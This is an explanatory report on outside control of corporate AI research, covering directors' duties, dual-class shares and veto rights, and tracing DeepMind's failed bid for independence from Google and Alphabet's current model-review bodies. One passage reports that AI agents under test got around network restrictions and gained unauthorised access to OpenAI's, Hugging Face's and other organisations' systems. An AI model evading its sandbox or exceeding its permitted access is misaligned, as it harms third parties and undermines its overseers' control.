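# Outside Control of Corporate AI Research: Veto Rights, Advisory Boards and Directors' Duties to Shareholders

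## Who decides what a company's AI researchers may do?

Outside control of corporate AI research is power over that research held by people who neither own the company nor work for it. A few companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, build most of the world's strongest AI systems. Some of them aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though companies' contracts define it differently. Their researchers answer to managers, the managers to a board of directors, and the directors to shareholders. Governments can regulate all of them, but proposals for outside control usually involve power that the company itself agrees to give away, by contract or in its founding documents.

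### The chain of command

Delaware company law governs Google's parent Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board directs every corporation unless the law or the company's founding document provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of votes can usually remove them without giving a reason. The board hires and fires the chief executive and oversees long-term plans, according to *The Delaware Way*, an official state guide. The chief executive appoints the people who decide which research projects get staff and computing power. Shareholders have no right to run the business day to day, according to the law textbook on Open Casebook. A shareholder who dislikes a project can complain, sell their shares, or try to change the board.

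In practice, much is left to the chief executive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve AI developers and found board-level oversight of risk at only three. Most of the twelve gave the chief executive substantial discretion over whether a model went ahead. The grades depend on what companies choose to publish, so they may not reflect some internal arrangements.

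Voting power need not match the size of a shareholder's stake, either. Many technology founders keep control through dual-class shares, in which some shares carry more votes than others. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares ten, and its Class C shares none. Insiders hold almost all the Class B shares. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold 27.4 and 25.3 per cent of the votes. Yet Class B makes up about 7 per cent of the company's stock, based on the share counts in Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Since a majority of voting power elects Alphabet's directors, Page and Brin can choose the entire board whenever they agree.

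Other shareholders have objected that the company "takes public shareholder money but refuses shareholders an equal voice", in the words of a proposal reproduced in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* by PRI, a network of investors. Alphabet's board replies that the structure shields the company from short-term pressure and lets it make large, long-term bets, including its work on AI. In June 2026, a proposal for equal voting received 31 per cent of the votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor's analysis, estimates that support was about 96 per cent excluding Class B votes, assuming that all of those were cast against the proposal. Anyone who wants outside control of research at such a company therefore has to persuade the founders, because the other shareholders could not impose it even if they were nearly unanimous.

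Much AI research is done in wholly owned subsidiaries, companies whose shares all belong to one parent. Google LLC, for example, is a wholly owned subsidiary of Alphabet. A subsidiary has its own directors and rules, and can look independent from outside. But the parent is the only shareholder and can replace the directors whenever it likes, so a promise of independence that exists only in the subsidiary's rules lasts only as long as the parent wants it to. For the promise to survive a change of mind by the parent, an outsider must hold a share or a contract that the parent cannot cancel alone. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, was a subsidiary when it asked Google for outside control of its research.

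### Duties, charters and contracts

Directors owe a fiduciary duty that limits how they may use their power. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide and to read critically what managers give them, though Delaware courts generally intervene only when directors fall drastically short. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own. Under a presumption called the business judgment rule, judges will not second-guess an informed decision made in good faith by directors without a conflict of interest, even if it turns out badly.

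A controlling shareholder, one with enough votes or other power to direct the company, also owes duties to the other shareholders. For deals between a company and its controllers, the Delaware Code defines a controller as someone who has a majority of the votes, the right to choose a majority of the board, or at least a third of the votes together with managerial power that amounts to the same control. Neither Page nor Brin alone holds a third of Alphabet's votes. Together they hold more than half, but the statute treats them as a control group only if they have an agreement or understanding with each other.

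A company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that sets its purpose, its classes of shares and any special powers. It can create a special-class share, which carries a particular power, such as electing a director, and often little or no claim on profits. A special-class share that carries a veto is called a golden share. A stockholder agreement is a contract between the company and one or more of its shareholders that often requires their consent for company decisions. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, the Delaware judge Laster (2024) describes an especially broad agreement, which required an investment bank's board to get the founder's written consent before taking any of eighteen kinds of action. The lawsuit was about whether a contract may restrict a board that much.

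Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and so is OpenAI's main business. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may weigh other people's interests only where that also serves the shareholders' financial interests, according to *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley. PBC directors therefore have more discretion, but outsiders gain no power over them. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the public that is supposed to benefit, and only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue over how directors balance these interests.

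### Why anyone wants power from outside

The usual argument for outside control is that shareholders can lose their investment but also collect the gains, while an accident with a powerful AI system may mostly harm people who had no stake in it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how, between May and July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got around network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and security tests. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a separate company. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. None of those organisations had a say in how the tests were run.

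Competition is another argument for outside control. Each company can slow its own work but not its rivals', so managers who privately think the pace is reckless may still keep up with it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the industry must slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. An outsider with no stake in winning might find it easier to call a halt, but a veto at one company leaves the others free to carry on. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this point, and suggest that binding stops on training and release should take effect only when a set number of laboratories have signed up.

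### From review to veto

The following example shows how forms of outside influence differ in strength. Suppose a company has trained a new model, and its own tests suggest that the model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. The chief executive thinks the safeguards are good enough and wants to release the model on Monday because a rival plans to launch on Thursday.

Published outside review is the weakest form. An independent evaluator tests the model and reports the problem. Customers and journalists read the report, and the company may hold back to avoid the embarrassment. But the evaluator cannot delay the launch by an hour, and it sees only what the company lets it see. For most laboratories this is still the limit of what outsiders can do, in the judgement of Rosenbacke and colleagues, who separate an evaluator with a desk in the building from a supervisor with independent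 funding and authority to stop things. (Three of the four work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have an interest in the matter.)

A company is free to ignore its advisory board's advice. The board's members might hear about the hospital problem weeks before the public does, and can put their case directly to the people deciding. Directors have some reason to listen, because the Delaware Code protects those who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care. Directors who postponed the launch on such advice would face little legal risk. In most circumstances, the same would be true if they weighed the advice and launched anyway. The advisers could then resign publicly, and the company could replace them or close the advisory board.

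An ethics board judges the ethics or safety of a company's work, and its decisions may be advisory or binding. If the board has only a right to be consulted before any release, the company must show it the test results and wait for its opinion. A company that asks too late will have to postpone the release, but the chief executive can still go ahead after the board has objected. If the company skips the consultation, the board may be able to sue for breach of contract, but a court might award money afterwards instead of delaying the launch.

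Outsiders can gain power inside a company by electing some of its directors. A charter can give a special class of shares the right to fill one or more board seats, and other shareholders cannot then remove those directors without cause. It can also give a particular director more than one vote. Anthropic has placed shares of this kind in a trust, and in the 2025 grading it was the only developer with a clear oversight body outside its board. Directors elected by outsiders can see the hospital test, question the chief executive and vote against the launch, and if they hold a majority of seats, they can order a delay or replace the chief executive. The outsiders still do not make the decision themselves, because their directors owe the same duties as the rest of the board and may conclude in good conscience that the launch should go ahead.

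A veto right is a legally enforceable power to stop a company from taking a specified action. For example, the holder of a veto over new models can block a release even if the chief executive and the directors want it to go ahead. A veto cannot make the company act, for example by fixing its safeguards or spending more on safety research. It also covers only the decisions on its list. The agents that reached Hugging Face were under test, so a veto over releases would not have applied to them. Rosenbacke and colleagues would extend the list to very large training runs and to letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. Even then, the holder has to know that something is wrong. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

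### Why owners resist

The stronger the form of outside control, the more say an owner gives up over extremely expensive computing resources. Alphabet's capital spending, much of it on data centres, reached $91.4 billion in 2025, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. The Information, a news outlet cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues, estimates that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A veto holder could leave such an investment idle for months while bearing none of the cost.

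Owners also reasonably worry that an outsider with a veto will make mistakes. The outsider will rarely get much credit for blocking a dangerous model, since the harm never happens, but may get a great deal of blame for letting one through. That could make the outsider too willing to refuse models that are safe and useful. Somebody also needs the power to remove a careless or biased veto holder, but giving that power to the company would remove much of the independence that made the veto worth having.

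### Three separate questions

People arguing about outside control often conflate three separate questions, which are whether an arrangement is lawful, whether owners will grant it, and whether it would work. A veto properly created in a company's charter could be lawful and effective, but never exist because the founders will not vote for it. Owners readily agree to an advisory board because it raises few legal problems and costs little, but it may change nothing. A sweeping veto written into a private contract might work well in practice and then fail in court, because the law gives management of the company to its board. So an executive who rejects outside control by citing duties to shareholders is making a legal claim, which can be checked. The real reason may be that the owners do not want to give up control.

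## What happened when DeepMind asked Google for outside control?

DeepMind's founders spent about seven years trying to move some control over their research outside Google. Google promised them an ethics board when it bought the company in 2014, discussed several plans for independence, and ended the talks in 2021 without giving up any control. The fullest account is *The Infinity Machine* (March 2026), journalist Sebastian Mallaby's book about Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind founder and its chief executive for most of its history. The publisher, Penguin Random House, advertises "unprecedented access" to Hassabis, so Mallaby knows DeepMind's side of the talks well. Google's executives might remember some of them differently.

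### What Google agreed to in 2014

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. They had hired a strong research team but had almost no revenue when Google bought the company in January 2014. Google has never disclosed the price. Dastin (2025) puts it at about $650 million in a Reuters investigation, *Google's top AI executive seeks the profound over profits and the "prosaic"*. Greylock, the venture-capital firm that Suleyman later joined, gives the same figure on its page *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*.

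According to Mallaby, the sale came with two unusual conditions. Google could not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and a review board would oversee ethics and safety. Efrati (2014) made both the sale and the promise of a board public on 26 January in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*. Don Harrison, who negotiated for Google, was uneasy that Google would have reduced control over a company it was buying.

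Google accepted the conditions anyway, probably because the founders could still refuse to sell. Facebook also wanted DeepMind. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in the Economist's magazine 1843, adds that DeepMind had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched out a plan to fund research by designing games. The founders had much less leverage once Google owned the company. They could still threaten to leave and take loyal researchers with them, and Hodson thinks this threat mattered a good deal because Google would rather have had those researchers at a semi-independent DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple.

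### One meeting at SpaceX

The review board's only known meeting took place in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk had put about $8 million into DeepMind in 2013 and has said he did so to monitor progress in AI. He was a rich, well-informed outsider who was frightened of the technology, so Google would have found his objections hard to ignore.

But before the end of the year, Musk and a group of AI researchers had founded OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind. Several of the researchers had worked at DeepMind, and former colleagues told Dastin that they had copied some of its plans. OpenAI disputes this. In a 2016 email to OpenAI's leaders, later made public in litigation, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that he feared it would create "one mind to rule the world".

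A review board cannot judge research it has not seen, and no company wants to show its plans to the backer of a competitor. That conflict of interest would have been enough to end the board in its original form. Stricter rules about outside interests might have prevented the conflict, but in 2015 few people knew enough about AGI to oversee it, and many of those who did had money or ambitions in the field. No account of the board mentions an outsider with the right to call a second meeting. If Google and DeepMind chose not to convene the board again, its members could do little except complain.

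### The reported agreement about AGI

Four years later, Hodson reported that Google had made a much stronger promise. In the year before the acquisition, the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if it ever existed. Google could not take control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own.

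The account of the contract's existence and terms comes from one anonymous person familiar with the transaction. A second anonymous source, close to both companies, told Hodson that all three DeepMind founders sat on the panel. Neither company has published the contract or named the panel's members. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about it, saying only that ethics oversight had been "a priority for us from the earliest days", which neither confirms nor denies the story. It is also unclear how this panel relates to the board that met at SpaceX.

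Later retellings have made the claim stronger. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a 2021 article in the Verge, describes the board as owning any AGI that DeepMind created, but Hodson wrote only of control. An owner can sell a technology or license it to anyone, while a panel with contractual control can decide only matters its contract covers.

Even if Hodson's source was right about everything, the agreement had weaknesses. After the sale, Google owned the other party to the contract, so the promise was secure only if somebody else had a right to enforce it. Hodson mentions nobody with such a right, though the founders might have secured one as part of the sale. The agreement also took effect only when AGI arrived. Somebody would have had to decide when a system qualified, and until then Google could keep using DeepMind's work in its products.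 Because all three founders were members of the panel, it may have done more to protect DeepMind from Google than to protect other people from DeepMind's work.

Google still had a lot of power over DeepMind in the meantime, as its treatment of the health division showed. In November 2018 Google announced that the division, which had its own outside review panel, would become part of Google Health. Hodson learned from freedom-of-information requests that partner hospitals had only three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind replied that no contracts had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospitals' consent.

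### Project Mario and the board of nine

By then DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking a firmer arrangement. In 2015 Google created Alphabet as a parent company for its businesses, and Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a separate company within the group. Google's self-driving car project, now called Waymo, soon did so. But according to three people who spoke to Dastin, Alphabet executives, including finance chief Ruth Porat, opposed the idea for DeepMind. They told Hassabis that AI was too strategic to spin off. They also pointed out that Waymo could expect many customers, while DeepMind had only Google.

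The campaign for independence continued under the name Project Mario. As Mallaby tells it, one plan would have placed DeepMind under a board of nine people, three from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent. The two sides got as far as a term sheet in 2016. A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers write the full contract, and most of its terms are usually not binding.

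If each member of the 3-3-3 board had one vote and a simple majority decided, a proposal would have needed five votes to pass. DeepMind and Alphabet would have had three each, so if they disagreed, whichever side persuaded two of the three independents would have won. For example, if DeepMind had built a system it considered too dangerous to release and Google wanted to put it into its search engine, Alphabet could have lost the vote even though it had paid for the technology. This almost never happens to the owner of a subsidiary.

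A 3-3-3 board would have let the independents settle disputes between DeepMind and Alphabet, but not restrain the two when they agreed. If both had wanted to release the system because a rival was about to launch something similar, they would have outvoted the independents six to three. This case is realistic, because DeepMind and Google came under the same competitive pressure after the success of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. *Book review*, a review of Mallaby's book on the forum LessWrong, quotes what Hassabis told Mallaby some months after that success: "This is wartime".

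If every decision had needed a higher threshold of seven votes out of nine, any three members voting together could have blocked it. The independents would then have had a veto, but so would Alphabet and DeepMind, and the board might often have been deadlocked. A deadlock would have kept DeepMind's technology in the laboratory if releasing it required the board's approval, but would have let Google go ahead if it could use the technology unless the board objected.

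The three independent members' protection from removal would have mattered as much as their votes. As DeepMind's only shareholder, Alphabet could have replaced any of them after one vote it disliked, unless someone else controlled their appointment and removal.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected that AI was central to Google's products. Google was building AI into its search engine, phones and data centres. Under the 3-3-3 plan, three DeepMind members and two independents could have withheld an important component from all of these, even if Google's three members voted against it.

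### A company without shareholders

Another of DeepMind's proposals, which the founders called a "global interest company", would have left it without a shareholder. It would have become a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that many charities use. Such a company normally has members instead of shareholders, so nobody can gain control by buying shares. Each member promises a small sum, often £1, towards the company's debts if it closes. The company's own rules set out who can be a member and how the members choose the board.

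Suleyman describes the plan in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar. An independent board of trustees would have sat alongside the directors who ran the company. Alphabet would have remained the main funder and received an exclusive licence to DeepMind's technology. In effect, Google would have given up ownership of DeepMind in exchange for a contract. It could still have used DeepMind's work in its products, but could no longer have replaced the people in charge or taken over a division at three days' notice.

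Alphabet's risk of being outvoted in this company would have depended on how many members, trustees or directors it could choose. If it chose none, it would have had no vote, but it would still have had influence through its money. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, about $660 million at the time, and a laboratory that needs that much every year has to listen to whoever provides it. If Alphabet could stop the funding from one year to the next, it would have had less need of a seat on the board.

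The founders therefore looked for money elsewhere. Mallaby reports that they planned to raise $5 billion and that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion of it. Hoffman was also a friend. He writes on Greylock's page that he had known Suleyman for more than a decade, and in 2022 the two founded Inflection, an AI company. The other $4 billion would have been harder to raise because a company limited by guarantee has no shares to sell. Its backers would have had to donate the money, lend it, or accept a contractual claim on future income.

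At the rate of DeepMind's 2019 losses, $5 billion would have lasted between seven and eight years. But its costs then rose steeply, and British filings that Dastin examined show that it spent more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital on operating expenses in the five years to 2024. At that rate, nearly $2 billion a year, the $5 billion would have run out in under three years. DeepMind would also have needed another supplier of computing power after the separation, unless Google was willing to keep selling it some.

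At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, Hassabis and other leaders told some of DeepMind's staff that the laboratory planned to break away from Google, according to three people who knew of the event. In 2018 the two sides produced another term sheet, which Mallaby says included $15 billion of funding over ten years. A binding commitment of that length would have made DeepMind much less dependent on Alphabet, which could not have punished an unwelcome decision by cutting the next year's budget. But the funding averaged $1.5 billion a year, less than DeepMind later spent as part of Google, so an independent DeepMind might have run short of money by the early 2020s and had to ask Alphabet for more.

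### How the talks ended

DeepMind's position weakened after 2018. Hodson described Larry Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, as a sympathiser and "the closest thing that Hassabis has to a boss". Page stepped down in December 2019, and Pichai took over while continuing to run Google. Suleyman, whom *Book review* describes as the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board, left DeepMind that year for a policy job at Google. None of the accounts says that these changes ended the talks, but DeepMind now had to negotiate without Suleyman and with Pichai, who had already objected to the plan.

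Google called off the negotiations in April 2021. Parmy Olson first reported the story in the Wall Street Journal the following month, relying partly on people familiar with the plans. The founders had asked for a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of Olson's report, also includes a partial spin-out among the options. The request for a nonprofit-like structure is consistent with the global interest company, though the summary does not use that name.

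Google kept the power to review DeepMind's work for itself. Olson identified the reviewing body as the Advanced Technology Review Council, whose members were mostly senior Google executives. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) adds that Suleyman was a member and that Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, was to join. This gave DeepMind some say, but far less than the 3-3-3 board, on which two independents could have tipped a vote against Alphabet. Two years later Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI laboratory. The new unit was called Google DeepMind, and according to its announcement, Hassabis told staff that they would be "joining forces".

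### The reasons Google gave

Several accounts record Google's objections, from the time of the sale to the end of the talks.

| When | Objection | Who raised it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | Google would have reduced control over a company it was buying | Don Harrison, Google's negotiator | Mallaby |
| 2015 | AI was too strategic to spin off, and DeepMind's only customer was Google | Alphabet executives, including Ruth Porat | Dastin, citing three unnamed people |
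| During Project Mario | AI was central to Google's products | Sundar Pichai | Mallaby |
| 2021 | A nonprofit-style structure made no sense after Google had spent so much on DeepMind | Google, in its reply to DeepMind | Olson, citing unnamed people |

These are commercial and practical objections. The published extracts from Mallaby's book do not record anyone at Google saying that the law forbade an independent DeepMind or that directors' duties to shareholders ruled it out. Neither Hodson's article nor the summaries of Olson's 2021 report mention fiduciary duty. The objection about money comes closest to a legal one, since a director who worried about shareholders would also ask why Alphabet should give up something that had cost it so much. But whether a deal is a bad use of money is a business judgement, and another board could lawfully have decided differently.

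The two term sheets also suggest that Google treated independence for DeepMind as something it could grant if it wished. Companies do not usually negotiate for years, and put $15 billion in writing, over a structure their lawyers have told them is illegal. This is only indirect evidence, because a term sheet leaves many legal problems for later and Google's lawyers may have raised some in private.

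Later events have supported some of the objections. DeepMind earned more than $7.8 billion in revenue over the five years to 2024, all of it from other parts of Google. After ChatGPT appeared, Google badly needed its AI researchers in one place, and it would have had much more trouble merging Google Brain with a company it did not own. Alphabet shareholders have good reason to be glad that the talks failed. But the same facts show why outside control is so hard to obtain later. The more useful DeepMind became to Google, the more Google stood to lose by letting anyone else decide what happened to the technology. Google gave the founders their strongest promises in 2014, when their company had no significant products.

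### What is on the record

Both companies have confirmed in general terms that they discussed DeepMind's structure. In 2021 a DeepMind spokesperson told the Verge that "we've discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" to support its research. In 2025 a Google spokesperson told Dastin that DeepMind had looked for "the best structure to achieve its goals". Neither statement mentions outside members with votes or the plan to break away that staff reportedly heard about in Scotland.

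Suleyman has spoken publicly about the search for outside oversight, and his book describes the global interest company. The figures for DeepMind's losses and its payments from Google come from official filings. Most of the rest depends on people's memories. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, and Hassabis refused several requests for an interview. Dastin's account of the push for autonomy also relies on unnamed sources, although ten of them agreed that the founders had tried to protect DeepMind from corporate interference. Mallaby is the main source for the make-up of the 3-3-3 board, the $5 billion plan and the contents of the term sheets. Neither company has published the term sheets, so the voting rules and the terms on which outsiders could have lost their seats remain unknown.

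### What became of the military ban

The ban on military uses was the simplest of the founders' conditions. It needed no board and no definition of AGI, and a breach would be comparatively easy to recognise. For some years, Google's published AI principles included a similar pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Google dropped that pledge in February 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote.

In April 2026 Google signed an agreement that lets the American military use its AI. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees publicly said they had resigned over it. One of them was Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, who writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that the contract has no restrictions against "killer robots or mass AI spying" and that its limits are weaker than those in OpenAI's contract. While trying to prevent the deal, Turner sent a proposal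 to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Nothing came of it before Google signed. Turner also writes that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign. He is describing a dispute he lost, but Axios independently reports both the deal and the resignations.

*Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary posted on LessWrong in July 2026, compares the deal with the 2014 terms and calls the outcome "a cautionary tale". It is less clear whether Google broke a contract. The original condition covered DeepMind's technology, which became difficult to separate from Google's after the 2023 merger. The founders may also have consented to a change, or the condition may have lapsed. No public account shows that anyone outside Google had the right to see the terms or to sue over them. The strongest action the founders could take was to leave. By April 2026, Suleyman had been gone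 for four years and Hassabis was running Google's AI.

### The founders' verdict

According to Mallaby, the founders came to see the years of negotiation as futile. In a 2023 80,000 Hours interview, *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, Suleyman says he spent "a huge amount" of his ten years at DeepMind trying to make outside oversight a core part of governance, including through Google's short-lived outside council of 2019. He calls the effort "a pretty painful exercise" and explains, "Naturally, power doesn't want that." He also describes Google as fairly well-intentioned but a traditional bureaucracy.

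Hassabis reached a similar conclusion about the governance structures he had sought, but he stayed and gained influence inside Google, where the merger put him in charge of nearly all AI research. That influence depended on his job. In August 2026 he stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), and the unit's new head reports to Pichai.

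It is also unclear how much outside control Hassabis wanted. People who know him told Dastin that he thinks he is the scientist best placed to develop AI safely. Around 2019 an OpenAI executive proposed that whichever laboratory came close to AGI should tell the other, and that the two should then work together. Four people familiar with the offer said Hassabis turned it down. Most of DeepMind's proposals would have given its leaders more freedom from Google, but the public would have gained only what the independent members or trustees were able and willing to enforce. In July 2026 Hassabis called for a standards body within the US government to oversee every company that builds the most advanced AI. It would be modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers.

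## How do listed companies oversee their AI research now?

Google has kept control of DeepMind's research since the talks ended in 2021. Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are all listed companies that develop AI, and none of them is known to have given an outsider a binding say over its AI research. Outside experts test some models before release, but Google can overrule them. Alphabet's shareholders have repeatedly voted on proposals about AI, and none of those on the 2026 ballot came close to passing.

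### Alphabet's board

Alphabet classes seven of its ten directors as independent. The other three are Page, Brin and Pichai. In its proxy statement to shareholders for the 2026 annual meeting, Alphabet says that the whole board oversees AI strategy and risk, and that its meetings cover AI "regularly and extensively". The board met eight times in 2025, which is enough to discuss strategy and budgets but hardly enough to look closely at each new model, so the directors depend heavily on what managers tell them.

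No committee of Alphabet's board has AI in its written remit. Until October 2025, the Audit and Compliance Committee oversaw nearly all of the company's major risks, including data privacy, human rights and damage to its reputation. Alphabet (2024) told shareholders that regular reports from this committee and from senior managers kept the board "deeply involved" in overseeing AI. In October 2025, the board split the work between this committee, renamed the Audit Committee, which kept financial matters and the reliability of Alphabet's infrastructure, and a new Risk and Compliance Committee, which took on legal, policy, reputational and operational risks.

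The new committee's remit, set out in Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee*, does not contain the word AI. Alphabet says the committee handles AI risks "as needed". But the remit excludes any risk that the full board oversees directly, and Alphabet also says the full board oversees AI. It is therefore unclear whether the committee or the board would handle a warning about a dangerous model.

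The committee can investigate any matter it thinks necessary, with access to all of Alphabet's records and employees, and can hire its own advisers at Alphabet's expense. Its members can report what they learn to the board, but nothing in its remit lets them halt a project themselves. The committee must meet at least four times a year. All three members also sit on the Audit Committee, which met thirteen times in 2025.

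Alphabet's new committee came out of an antitrust lawsuit, though *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, the data vendor's analysis, treats it as a response to investors who wanted AI oversight. Two Michigan pension funds led the derivative suit over Google's alleged monopolies, in which shareholders sued the company's directors and executives on its behalf. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the settlement called for a separate board committee on risk and compliance, and for a committee of senior vice-presidents reporting to Pichai. The judge entered the final judgment on 22 October 2025, the same day that Alphabet adopted the new committee's remit.

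An investor proposal in 2023 had already questioned whether Alphabet's old Audit and Compliance Committee could oversee matters such as data privacy and AI, but it won only 8.4 per cent of the vote, according to ICCR (2023), a coalition of faith-based and other investors. The lawsuit had more effect. Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reports that an outsider, the federal court, can still enforce the reforms promised in the settlement. But the judge can only hold Alphabet to the settlement, which is about complying with the law. If DeepMind started a lawful but reckless experiment, the court would have no obvious reason to intervene.

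### Who can stop a model?

The power to hold back a model lies lower down in the company. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the Launch Review forum within Google DeepMind approves the release of models. Other reviewers check the products that Google builds with them. In describing the forum, Google does not list its members, give its voting rules or say whether Pichai can overrule it. Because the forum reviews launches, a model could be trained and used internally for months before the members had to decide anything.

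Two other bodies have less direct influence. The AGI Futures Council, an internal group of senior managers and Alphabet directors, advises the board and management on the long-term risks and benefits of AGI. The Trust and Compliance Council supports the board's new risk committee. Its co-chair Kent Walker is Alphabet's chief legal officer and president of global affairs, according to the proxy statement. The failed 3-3-3 board would have given three independent members a vote. The nearest equivalents on the AGI Futures Council are any independent Alphabet directors who sit on it, and they owe their duties to Alphabet and its shareholders.

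Google's main written rules for dangerous models are in its Frontier Safety Framework. It sets Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. They cover areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and, since a recent update, the manipulation of users. Google tests for these abilities early and sets an alert threshold below the critical level to leave a safety buffer. According to a 2025 Google report, the company may test more often or change the threshold if models are improving so fast that the buffer looks too small.

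Suppose a new model becomes much better at breaking into computer networks and passes the alert threshold. Google's staff would examine how close it was to the critical level and what safeguards it needed. The critical level describes what a model could do without safeguards, so Google could release a model that had reached it if Google itself judged the safeguards good enough.

Outsiders can contribute evidence. Before releasing Gemini 3 in late 2025, Google gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, access to the model. It also obtained assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, which it calls independent evaluators, and published a report on why it considered the model safe to release. A bad result from any of them might well have delayed the launch. But in its 2025 report, Google says only that it "may" use outside evaluators when it needs their expertise, so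 it could presumably have launched without asking them.

### The directors of DeepMind's British company

DeepMind still exists as a British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, with its own directors. Large British companies must publish a yearly statement on how their directors have promoted the company's success while considering employees, customers and others. DeepMind's statement for 2024, *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, is short and names none of the directors. According to the statement, the company does research and development for the rest of the Alphabet group, and other Alphabet companies employ its entire workforce.

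DeepMind's reporting is also unusual for a company with its own board. Its managers report to Alphabet's board on research collaborations, business relationships and compliance, and DeepMind's directors receive the same information. This is not improper in a wholly owned subsidiary. But even outsiders with a majority of the seats on DeepMind's board would have little control over the research, because the researchers work for other companies and Alphabet could move a project elsewhere in the group. An arrangement like the one the founders wanted would now have to bind Google or Alphabet as well as DeepMind.

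### The changes of 2026

When Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind in August 2026, he also became Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and development of the Gemini models. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice-president under Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive. Hassabis told staff that AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical. Google DeepMind is a unit of a larger company, so the title of chairman does not imply that he chairs a board of directors, and no account of the change describes the role as including any power to stop a project.

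Google made the change while it was under pressure to move faster. Its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late, and it had lost senior researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026), citing one unnamed person, describes a meeting in April at which Brin urged hundreds of DeepMind staff to speed up. Brin is a director and holds a quarter of Alphabet's votes. He, Page and Pichai make up the board's Executive Committee, which did not meet in 2025, so a list of committee meetings would be a poor guide to his influence over research.

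Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time, after 27 years at the company, to start Discovery Loop, a PBC that aims to automate scientific and engineering research. Dean told the New York Times that being outside a public company leaves room for decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. Discovery Loop will not be entirely independent of Alphabet, which is a founding investor and will supply its computing power.

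Later in August, news emerged that Google was moving about 90 people who work on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation. The team assesses Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) says the move, planned for early September, would bring the team closer to lobbying and public policy staff. Some staff feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, a summary by the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech, adds the fear that the team would lose access.

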